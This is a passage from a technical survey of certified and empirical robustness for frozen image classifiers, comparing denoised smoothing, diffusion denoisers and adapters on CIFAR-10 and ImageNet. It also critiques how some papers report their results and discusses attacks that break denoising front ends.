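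Salman and colleagues tested smoothing on ordinary classifiers with no denoiser. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, a deeper and narrower ResNet-110 had a clean accuracy of about 10%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes, at the noise level that suited a radius of 0.25.

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training the classifier on noisy images. That isn't possible with a frozen backbone, but a denoiser can make each noisy copy more like the images the backbone was trained on. If the denoiser were perfect, the backbone would receive the original image every time and every vote would be the same. In practice, p depends on how often the leftover error changes the backbone's prediction.

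### Denoised smoothing with full access

Salman and colleagues borrowed existing denoiser designs but trained the networks themselves. The main design was DnCNN, a plain convolutional network that other researchers had developed for removing Gaussian noise from photographs. On CIFAR-10 they also tried a version with twice as many channels per layer and a second design called MemNet, and on ImageNet they used only DnCNN because of limited graphics memory. They trained a separate denoiser for each σ on pixel reconstruction, on matching the backbone's predictions (the stability loss), or on both:

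reconstruction loss = E ‖ g(x + η) − x ‖²

stability loss = E CE( f(g(x + η)), label that f gives to x )

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when f gives that label a low probability. With full access to f, the defender can compute the gradient of the stability loss directly.

The stability loss is closely matched to the certificate because it raises the chance that f gives a noisy copy the same label as the clean image. It also trains the denoiser to preserve the backbone's mistakes. This seems to do little harm, since Salman and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the backbone's labels with the true ones.

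On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained from scratch on the stability loss did best. This took too much compute on ImageNet, so the denoisers there were trained on the reconstruction loss first and then fine-tuned on the stability loss. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed model in brackets.

| Model | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
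| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, no denoiser | 7 (10) | 3 (9) | 0 (9) | 0 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, denoiser | 56 (72) | 41 (62) | 28 (62) | 19 (44) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 trained on noisy images | 59 (77) | 45 (77) | 31 (65) | 21 (65) |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, no denoiser | 32 (49) | 4 (12) | 2 (12) | 0 (0) |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, denoiser | 50 (67) | 33 (60) | 20 (60) | 14 (38) |
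| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 62 (70) | 52 (70) | 45 (62) | 39 (62) |

Salman and colleagues treat a classifier trained on noise as the upper limit for their method. On CIFAR-10 the frozen classifier comes within two to four points of that limit. On ImageNet the gap is 19 points at radius 0.5 and 25 points at radius 1.0.

The denoiser probably limits the ImageNet results by removing detail that a better backbone could have used. At radius 0.5, noise-trained classifiers improve quickly with size, from 36% for a ResNet-18 to 44% for a ResNet-34 and 52% for a ResNet-50. With a denoiser in front of a frozen network, the same three sizes give 29%, 32% and 33%.

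### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model that others had trained to generate images. They trained nothing themselves. A diffusion model learns to undo noise at many levels, or timesteps. At timestep t, its training input is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,  ε ~ N(0, I)

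where αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Randomized smoothing produces x + η, which has no shrinking factor in front of x. Multiplying it by √αₜ gives the right form, and the noise levels then match if αₜσ² = 1 − αₜ, or

σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

The defender picks σ, solves for αₜ and looks up the timestep. Diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1.0 on the model's scale. This corresponds to the timestep where αₜ = 0.5.

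To generate a picture, a diffusion model runs through hundreds of steps. Each step estimates the clean image and then mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues run the model once and keep the first estimate of the clean image. If ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise, that estimate is

x̂ = ( xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂ ) / √αₜ

One reason to denoise in a single step is to save computation, because every certificate already needs thousands of noisy copies. The other is accuracy. At the first step the model already has all the information about x that it will get, and each further step destroys some of it by adding noise. The full process gives sharper pictures, but some of the detail is invented, and frozen classifiers recognize the blurry one-step pictures more often. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes the extra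 variance of multi-step denoising to the noise added by the additional steps.

The fresh noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to be the problem. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that takes 18 steps and adds no noise. At σ = 0.5, it raised the clean accuracy of a frozen ViT on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 71.6% to 73.1%, and that of a frozen Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network with wide layers) from 64.0% to 73.0%. But it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy, while the main certified results use one.

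On CIFAR-10, the main experiment combined a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with a ViT-B/16 that was 97.9% accurate without any defence. On ImageNet, it combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer that was 88.6% accurate. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5 (clean accuracy 82.8%) and 54.3% at radius 1.0 (clean accuracy 77.1%). With the DnCNN denoiser, certified accuracy at the same radii was 33% and 14%.

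These figures overstate the denoiser's contribution because the backbone also changed. CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison. Carlini and colleagues repeated their test with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, ran the diffusion denoiser in front of a ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues had used. The table gives certified accuracy to the nearest per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

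| Denoiser and frozen CIFAR-10 classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built denoiser, ResNet-110 | 56 (72) | 41 (62) | 28 (62) | 19 (44) |
| Diffusion, ResNet-110 | 61 (78) | 45 (78) | 31 (62) | 23 (62) |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet | 71 (84) | 56 (84) | 40 (84) | 26 (66) |
| Diffusion, ViT-B/16 | 77 (88) | 63 (88) | 45 (88) | 32 (77) |

With the same classifier architecture, the diffusion model gains only three to five points over the older denoisers. Most of the improvement from the first row to the last came with the better classifiers. The comparison is imperfect because the ResNet-110s came from different training runs and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images. Even a small lead is impressive, though, because the diffusion model was trained without a classifier, while the older denoisers were trained on the stability loss with gradients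 from the classifier they protected.

The diffusion model's advantage may come from training at many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained new diffusion models on restricted sets of levels and measured a frozen ViT's accuracy on the denoised CIFAR-10 images. For noise of σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained on that level alone, 68.1% with one trained on three levels including that one, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

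### The cost in clean accuracy

Smoothing lowers accuracy on unattacked images because the defender adds noise to every image. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. The ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, in per cent, show this trade-off.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.6 | – | – | – | – | – |
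| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros occur because, with the 10,000 copies used here, no radius above 0.8 can be certified at σ = 0.25, however good the classifier is.

Published summaries usually give the result for the best σ at each radius, so the certified accuracies of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0 belong to two different models. A service has to choose one. With σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy would be 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Its clean accuracy would be 77.1%, which is 11.5 points below the undefended classifier.

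Clean accuracy falls more steeply on CIFAR-10. The ViT drops from 97.9% without a defence to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same three noise levels, and the Wide-ResNet drops to 33.2% at the highest. Image size probably explains much of this, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel before the object becomes unrecognizable.

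Hedayatnia and colleagues derive where the error in a one-step diffusion estimate comes from. Substituting the noisy image into the formula for x̂ gives

x̂ = x + σ (ε − ε̂)

with σ on the diffusion model's own scale. Any mistake in the estimated noise is multiplied by σ, and the mistakes themselves may grow as the image gets harder to read. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between the clean and the denoised picture rose steadily with σ, both in ℓ2 length and on a measure of perceived similarity.

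### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have raised certified accuracy mainly by no longer freezing the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the state of the art for a method that keeps the diffusion model fixed and fine-tunes the classifier on its worst denoised images. On ImageNet they report certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5, with 79% clean accuracy, and 29% at radius 3.0, with 68% clean accuracy. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine points. On CIFAR-10 their ResNet-110 reaches 54.6% at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, well above the frozen ViT of 2022, but at radius 0.25 it reaches 69.6%, below the ViT's 76.7%.

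*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ vary from image to image instead of using a single σ for all of them. The smoothing theorem allows this only if σ stays constant around each image, so the method uses one smoothed model to choose σ and a second to classify. Both models run behind an off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser, and both need a certificate. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the certificates' error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier variable-noise methods at CIFAR-10 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The method takes about 60% more computation at inference.

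Two papers address weaknesses of smoothing itself. *RRISE* (2026) tries to replace most of the sampling with a learned estimate of the radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) replaces smoothing with networks whose structure limits how fast their outputs can change, which gives a certificate without sampling but requires a specially built classifier. For a backbone that must stay frozen, the 2025 papers on diffusion denoising still used the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues as their baseline.

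### Small radii and statistical guarantees

The certified radii are small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 colour steps, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 12. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies of the image, a defender would need noise with a standard deviation σ above 3, more than three times the range from black to white. No denoiser could recover the picture from that much noise, so these certificates guarantee almost nothing against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most other tests.

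Each certificate also has a small chance of overstating the radius. At the usual setting, this chance is at most 0.1%, which allows about 50 false certificates in 50,000 images. *LipNeXt* argues that this rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. That seems too strong in general, because a defender can lower the error rate by classifying more copies of each image, although the procedure already uses thousands or tens of thousands.

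In everyday use, a service would take a much smaller vote, perhaps a hundred copies, and abstain when the result is close. When Cohen and colleagues tested this on unattacked ImageNet images, the smoothed classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions far more common without leaving the certified radius by choosing a change that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that the true majority label stays the same, but a small sample may not identify it.

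## Certified tests that compare denoisers with adapters

A defender who uses randomized smoothing can train internal adapters to help the backbone cope with the noise, instead of putting a denoiser in front of it. Fu and Wang compared adapters with denoisers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Certifying Adapters*. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, put a denoiser and adapters in the same model. All three studies use the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues, which should make their figures comparable, but the adapters' very large lead on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the way the researchers added the noise. The ImageNet results are closer and easier to trust.

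### Training the backbone on noisy images

Fu and Wang argue that a large vision transformer (ViT) doesn't need a denoiser, because it has enough capacity to learn what noisy images look like. They first tested this with prompt tuning, which leaves the backbone frozen and adds trainable vectors to the sequence of patch vectors at each layer. A prompt-tuned ViT labelled noisy images more accurately than a ViT behind a DnCNN denoiser at every noise level they tried. A prompt-tuned ResNet did worse than the ViTs, and they infer that the approach works better with more complex backbones. That inference is shaky, since a ViT is usually more accurate than a ResNet to begin with.

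The main experiments tuned a ViT-B/16 on noisy images in four ways: with prompts of length 100, rank-2 updates, bottleneck adapters and, for comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

Deng and colleagues split the classifier into a frozen feature extractor z and a final linear layer. Their adapter a reads the same noisy image as the extractor, and they add the two outputs:

class scores = linear layer( z(x + η) + a(x + η) )

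The adapter for a ViT consists of rank-4 updates, while the adapter for a ResNet-110 is the convolutional part of a ResNet-18, which runs beside the frozen network. The ResNet adapter has roughly 11 million weights and the frozen network only 1.7 million, so the ResNet results are weak evidence about small adapters.

### A large lead on CIFAR-10

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent for five models that all use a ViT-B/16 classifier. The second column matters as much as the scores.

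| Model | Columns refer to | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 updates (Fu and Wang) | Noise level σ | 98.2 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| All weights tuned (Fu and Wang) | Noise level σ | 94.0 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Rank-4 updates (Deng and colleagues) | Certified radius | 97.1 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 92.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen classifier | Certified radius | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
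| Diffusion denoiser, all classifier weights tuned (Jang and colleagues) | Certified radius | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

Fu and Wang claim to beat denoised smoothing by more than 20 points, but their table seems to compare two different quantities. They label its columns with σ, but they copy the other methods' scores from earlier papers, where the same columns give certified accuracy at a radius. For example, the diffusion denoiser's 76.7% and 63.0% are certified accuracies at radii 0.25 and 0.5, both from one model with σ = 0.25.

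Their own scores look like plain accuracy on noisy images, with no attack or certified radius. For the rank-2 updates, the reported certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy in every CIFAR-10 column, for instance 98.2% against 97.0%. A smoothed classifier cannot have a certified accuracy above its own clean accuracy, because certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly. Deng and colleagues measured their rank-4 model's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images and got very similar numbers: 98.2% at σ = 0.25, 97.9% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 1.0.

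Fu and Wang list an even stranger result for ImageNet in the same table, where rank-2 updates at σ = 0.5 give a certified accuracy of 61.1% but a clean accuracy of 3.9%. The 3.9% is presumably the accuracy of a single pass on images without noise. A network tuned only on noisy images can do badly on cleaner ones. For example, a rank-4 model that Deng and colleagues trained on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 was 46.0% accurate at that noise level but only 29.1% at σ = 0.25.

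Fu and Wang also plot certified accuracy against radius, which is the right way to compare the methods. Their tuned models lead in the CIFAR-10 plots too, but the only denoisers in those plots are DnCNN and SUNet. The plots omit the diffusion denoiser, which has the best scores of any denoiser in their table.

### Noise before or after enlargement

Deng and colleagues report 92.8% at radius 1.0. They state the radius explicitly, so confusing it with σ can't explain their results, but image size might. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction to reach the usual input size of a ViT-B/16. Researchers can add the noise before or after enlarging the image, and the order greatly changes what the certificate means.

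If the enlargement copies each pixel into a 7 × 7 block and the noise comes afterwards, the network receives 49 versions of every original colour value, each with its own random error. Averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √49 = 7. Noise of σ = 1.0, which would nearly wipe out a small picture, therefore does about as much damage as noise of σ = 0.14 would at the original size.

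The radius shrinks by the same factor. If an attacker changes the small picture by δ, each entry of δ appears 49 times in the large one, so the length of the change grows from ‖δ‖ to 7‖δ‖. A certificate with radius 1.0 on the large picture therefore guarantees a radius of only about 0.14 on the small one. A change of that length, spread evenly over all the colour values, would move each by less than one colour step. Smoother enlargement methods give similar factors.

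Several results fit this explanation. Fu and Wang's rank-2 model scored 98.2% under noise of σ = 0.25, slightly above the 97.9% that Carlini and colleagues reported for a ViT-B/16 without noise. Ordinary fine-tuning also did very well, at 83.6% with σ = 1.0, so the adapters can't fully explain the jump. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B/16, but behind a diffusion denoiser that works on 32-pixel images, so the noise had to be added before the images were enlarged. Their model's clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 was 49.6%. The adapters' lead largely disappears on ImageNet, where the photographs don't need to be enlarged from 32 pixels.

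This explanation is an inference, because neither adapter paper specifies the resolution at which the noise is added. It may also be incomplete. Deng and colleagues report a large increase for the ResNet-110 as well, from 23.0% to 62.0% at radius 1.0 and from 7.6% to 43.8% at radius 2.25. That network normally takes 32-pixel images, so enlargement doesn't obviously explain its results. Repeating the ViT experiments with noise added to the 32-pixel images would settle the main question. Until that is done, the CIFAR-10 figures shouldn't count as evidence that adapters beat denoisers.

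### The certificate for closed models

Fu and Wang also tested their variant for closed models, in which an auxiliary network generates a pattern to add to each image. With a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they report 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, compared with 60% with a DnCNN denoiser. Their variant's certified accuracy is close to the diffusion denoiser's at small radii and higher beyond a radius of about 0.4.

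The order of operations matters here too. Writing q(x) for the pattern and s for its strength, their formula for the classifier's input is

clip( x + s · q(x) ) + η

where "clip" keeps the colour values within range. The noise η comes last, so the smoothing theorem covers changes to the picture after the pattern has gone in. An attacker changes x itself, however, and this may also change q(x). Nothing in the formula prevents a small change in x from causing a much larger change in the pattern. If the implementation follows the formula, the stated radius doesn't protect the original image. Adding the noise first and computing the pattern from the noisy image would solve this, since the auxiliary network would then be part of the function that the theorem covers.

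### Closer results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fu and Wang report that the diffusion denoiser outperforms rank-2 updates, by 71.1% to 61.1% in the σ = 0.5 column and 54.3% to 39.0% in the σ = 1.0 column. If their figures for the adapters are accuracies under noise, this comparison understates the denoiser's lead. The matching figures for the denoiser would be its clean accuracies at the same noise levels, 77.1% and 60.0%, which would increase the gaps from 10 and 15 points to 16 and 21. But the denoiser was also paired with a larger classifier, a BEiT-large, while the adapters used a ViT-B/16.

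The type of adapter made a bigger difference than that. At σ = 0.5, bottleneck adapters reached only 24.1% and prompts 38.7%, while fine-tuning all the weights reached 62.4%. Bottleneck adapters had about forty times as many trainable weights as the rank-2 updates, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain their poor score. Unsuitable training settings may be the cause, and another research group might find a much smaller gap between bottleneck adapters and rank-2 updates.

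Deng and colleagues got better results with adapters, partly by using a larger backbone. The table shows their certified accuracy, in per cent, for a ViT-L/16, alongside the figures they cite for other methods.

| Model on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen BEiT-large | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
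| Rank-4 updates, ViT-L/16 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, ViT-L | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |

The denoising method DiffSmooth cleans each noisy copy, adds noise again and then classifies the result. This multiplies the number of images the classifier has to process. The masked autoencoder is a ViT that learns during pre-training to reconstruct clean images from noisy, partly hidden ones, and then receives a classification layer.

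The adapters perform about as well as DiffSmooth. They differ by about two points or less at every radius, and each of Deng and colleagues' figures has a margin of error of about four points because they certified 500 images. Their claim to beat every method that doesn't use diffusion is true only up to radius 1.5, because the masked autoencoder does better at 2.0 and 3.0.

The adapters lead the plain diffusion denoiser by 4 points at radius 0.5 and by 16 points at 1.5. But Deng and colleagues tuned their model on labelled noisy images, while the BEiT-large classifier used with the denoiser was never trained on noisy or denoised images. The two classifiers also had different pre-training. A fairer comparison would use a denoiser with a classifier tuned on its output, which is close to Deng and colleagues' proposal to combine diffusion and adapters.

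### Hallucinated images

Jang and colleagues built FT-CADIS, which combines a frozen diffusion denoiser with a tuned classifier that takes the denoiser's output. The main obstacle is that a denoiser has to estimate what the noise has hidden, and under heavy noise it sometimes adds features of the wrong class, producing what they call a hallucinated image.

Carlini and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning a classifier on denoised images with the original labels. Jang and colleagues object that this treats hallucinated images like any others. If the denoiser turns a dog into something that looks like a cat, the classifier learns to call cat-like pictures dogs. Their training procedure tries to leave these images out:

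1. Add noise to several copies of a training image and denoise each one.
2. Keep the copies that the current classifier labels correctly, and treat the rest as hallucinated.
3. If no copy passes, keep the one with the highest score for the true label.
4. Select again at every training step, because the classifier gradually learns to recognize denoised images.

The first part of the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the copies that passed. With M copies x̂₁, …, x̂_M, true label y and classifier f, it is

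selective loss = (1/M) · Σ CE( f(x̂ᵢ), y ), summed over the copies kept

The second part is adversarial, and it applies only when all M copies pass:

adversarial loss = max over i and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x̂ᵢ + δ), ȳ )

Here ȳ is the average of the classifier's predicted probabilities over the M copies, and KL measures how far a prediction is from that average. The search for δ uses PGD and starts from the denoised image, so it needs gradients through the classifier but not through the much larger diffusion model. The total loss is the selective loss plus λ times the adversarial loss.

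The selection rule doesn't distinguish poor denoising from classifier error, so a denoised image of a dog that still looks like a dog counts as hallucinated if the classifier gets it wrong. Repeating the selection reduces this problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised the average certified radius (counting misclassified images as zero) from 0.626, with the first selection kept fixed, to 0.783.

Other CIFAR-10 tests at the same noise level show what each part contributes. They tuned all the classifier's weights, so they test the losses and not the adapters.

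| Training on CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | Average radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.784 | 48.1 | 23.7 |
| Selective loss also uses hallucinated images | 0.726 | 52.4 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial loss applies to every image | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Cross-entropy on all denoised images | 0.633 | 54.4 | 17.3 |

Without the restriction on the adversarial loss, the classifier in this set-up falls to about the level of random guessing. Jang and colleagues remove hallucinated images from the selective loss, arguing that training on them harms generalization. Including these images raised clean accuracy by about four points, but leaving them out helped at larger radii, so the selection seems to trade some clean accuracy for robustness.

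Raising the weight λ involves a similar trade-off. At σ = 0.5, increasing it from 0.5 to 8 reduced clean accuracy from 75.7% to 68.6% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5%.

### A denoiser with adapters behind it

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues trained rank-4 updates to the query and value matrices of a ViT-B/16, along with the final classification layer. They used the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues for the denoiser and kept it frozen. Certified accuracy rose from 71.1% to 71.9% at radius 0.5, from 54.3% to 60.1% at 1.0 and from 29.5% to 39.4% at 2.0. Clean accuracy was nearly unchanged at the two lower noise levels and rose from 60.0% to 66.2% at σ = 1.0.

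These gains don't isolate the effect of the adapters, because the classifier also changed. The earlier system used a frozen BEiT-large. The newer one used a ViT-B/16, which is less than a third of the size and was pre-trained differently, on two billion image-caption pairs. The improvement is more impressive in a smaller network, but the extra pre-training data may have contributed to it.

Hedayatnia and colleagues provide a check on this, since they tested three versions of one backbone, a BEiT-v2 base, behind the same diffusion model. The next table compares their results with those for the two ViT-B/16 systems because all these classifiers have about 87 million parameters. Certified accuracy is in per cent.

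| ImageNet model, base-size classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-4 updates, no denoiser (Deng and colleagues) | 71.8 | 53.6 | 45.8 | 34.2 |
| Denoiser, frozen classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| Denoiser, rank-4 updates (Jang and colleagues) | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 |
| Denoiser, classifier tuned on random denoised images (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 |
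| Denoiser, classifier tuned on worst-case denoised images (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

Tuning the classifier on random denoised images, with the backbone held fixed, raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 30% to 39%. Jang and colleagues report almost exactly the same improvement when they also changed the backbone, which suggests that tuning accounts for most of their improvement. The evidence is limited because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images.

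Adapters alone did about as well as the denoiser with a frozen classifier at radius 1.0, and better at the other radii. Adding a denoiser to the rank-4 updates seems to add 5 to 7 points at radii 1.0 and 2.0 but nothing at 0.5 and 1.5. Part of this gain may come from the better pre-training of the ViT-B/16 that Jang and colleagues used. They report no run of their own with adapters alone, which would have separated the two effects.

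The low-rank updates give nearly the same certified radius as tuning all the weights. For the same ViT-B/16 at σ = 0.5, Jang and colleagues measured an average certified radius of 1.001 with low-rank updates and 1.013 with all the weights trainable. They give 0.896 for a diffusion denoiser with no tuning, but don't name the classifier used for that figure.

They also cite a method by Jeong and Shin that instead fine-tunes the diffusion model and leaves a ViT-B/16 frozen. Its average radius was 0.743, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 39.8%, compared with 60.1% for the adapters behind a frozen denoiser. Jeong and Shin also combined several noise levels to balance accuracy and robustness, so this gap is weaker evidence for putting the trainable weights in the classifier than it appears.

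### Two ways to use difficult images

Hedayatnia and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of difficult images from Jang and colleagues. They train on the worst denoised images, which they find by adjusting the noise. This requires differentiating through the diffusion model, normally for one step per image. They keep the true label even if the image has lost its original content.

Their training didn't collapse, unlike training with the unrestricted adversarial loss. A ResNet-110 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 46.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 42.8% after training on random denoised images and 23.0% with no tuning. Adversarial training on unfiltered images can therefore work behind a denoiser. The collapse that Jang and colleagues saw may be due to the strength or form of their attack, or to the higher noise level in their experiment.

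The benefit of tuning also depends on the backbone. For the ResNet-110, training on random denoised images added nearly 20 points at radius 1.0. Similar tuning by Carlini and colleagues raised a ViT-B/16 by only about 3 points, from 32.1% to 35.5%. Jang and colleagues raised the ViT's figure to 39.9%, but clean accuracy at that noise level fell from 81.5% to 74.9%.

### Other approaches from 2025 onwards

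Some newer methods train an encoder to handle noise from the start, so they need neither a denoiser nor adapters. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) pre-trains an encoder on the relationship between noisy and clean images, then fine-tunes it with a linear classification layer. It claims better results than classical randomized smoothing with a fraction of the computation of diffusion-based methods. But the method requires its own pre-training, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep an existing backbone frozen.

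*Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* applies the adapter approach to frozen models that match medical images with text. One version learns image and text prompts from a few labelled examples. Another needs no labels and tunes low-rank updates at test time, using noisy copies of the input to make the model's predictions more confident.

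Tuning at test time complicates the certificate because the smoothing theorem assumes that one fixed network classifies every noisy copy in the vote. If the defender tunes the weights separately for each image, an attacker who changes the image may also change the network that classifies it. The guarantee then needs a further argument, such as a proof that the tuned weights stay the same for every image within the certified radius.

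## Attack tests of denoising front ends

Most denoising front ends run once per image and have no robustness certificate, so the evidence about their robustness comes from attacks, which give only upper bounds.

### Autoencoders on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio tested four ordinary classifiers on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong label. They measured robustness by the average distortion needed, so a larger figure means a more robust model.

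The front end was an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. It was trained to turn attacked images back into the originals and to leave clean images unchanged. On images that fooled the classifiers almost every time without it, the front end cut the error rate to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when it had been trained on attacks against a different classifier.

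Then they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together.

| MNIST classifier | Clean accuracy alone (%) | Clean accuracy with autoencoder (%) | Distortion needed alone | Distortion needed with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 98.2 | 97.9 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 98.4 | 98.1 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 98.0 | 97.9 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
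| Convolutional network | 99.1 | 98.9 | 0.095 | 0.038 |

With the autoencoder in place, the attacker needed 41% to 60% less distortion.

Training on too narrow a set of attacks can't be the whole explanation. Gu and Rigazio also trained an autoencoder on random Gaussian noise, with no adversarial images. It also corrected most of the known attacks but left the combined network easier to attack. When they instead trained the classifiers themselves with a penalty on sudden changes in their outputs, the distortion needed for a successful attack rose by 8% to 27%. This method can't be used with a frozen backbone because it requires training the classifier.

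### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues, as described earlier, trained their denoiser to match the classifier's activations instead of pixels. If x* is the attacked version of a clean image x, and f_l(x) stands for the classifier's activations at layer l, their feature-matching loss is

L = ‖ f_l(g(x*)) − f_l(x) ‖₁

where the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. They called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser. In their ImageNet tests it did far better than a denoiser trained on pixels, and better than a classifier trained on attacks against several other networks (ensemble adversarial training). The table gives accuracy in per cent for Inception v3.

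| Defence | Clean | Attacked, up to 4 colour steps | Attacked, up to 16 colour steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 |
| Denoiser guided by features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Denoiser guided by logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Denoiser trained on class labels | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

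In the last row, the label-trained denoiser was more accurate on images with small attacks than on clean ones, which should have raised suspicion. An attack that uses the true label can leave a trace of that label in the image, as Liao and colleagues themselves describe, and the denoiser may have learned to use that trace.

A version of the denoiser also won the defence track of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, ahead of 106 other teams. The organizers tested it against 156 attacks submitted by other entrants, who could not practise on the denoiser. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a report on transferable attacks, reasonably takes the result as evidence of robustness to the transfer attacks of the time.

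When Athalye and Carlini ran PGD on the whole pipeline, accuracy fell to 0% with changes of at most 4 colour steps, a quarter of the largest budget in the original tests. They could also make the model give any label they chose, with a 100% success rate.

In the original paper, the guided denoiser's output contains more pixel noise than the attacked image, because the denoiser subtracts slightly more than the attacker added and also makes changes of its own that happen to help the classifier. This helps explain why the denoiser was so easy to turn against its classifier, since a front end with that much influence can presumably be steered into adding harmful changes too.

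### Gradient masking and the straight-through attack

The guided denoiser had usable gradients. Other front ends show gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial inputs that exist nearby. The gradients may be zero, as with rounding, vary at random, or point in unhelpful directions. PGD then fails to find those inputs, which makes the model look robust.

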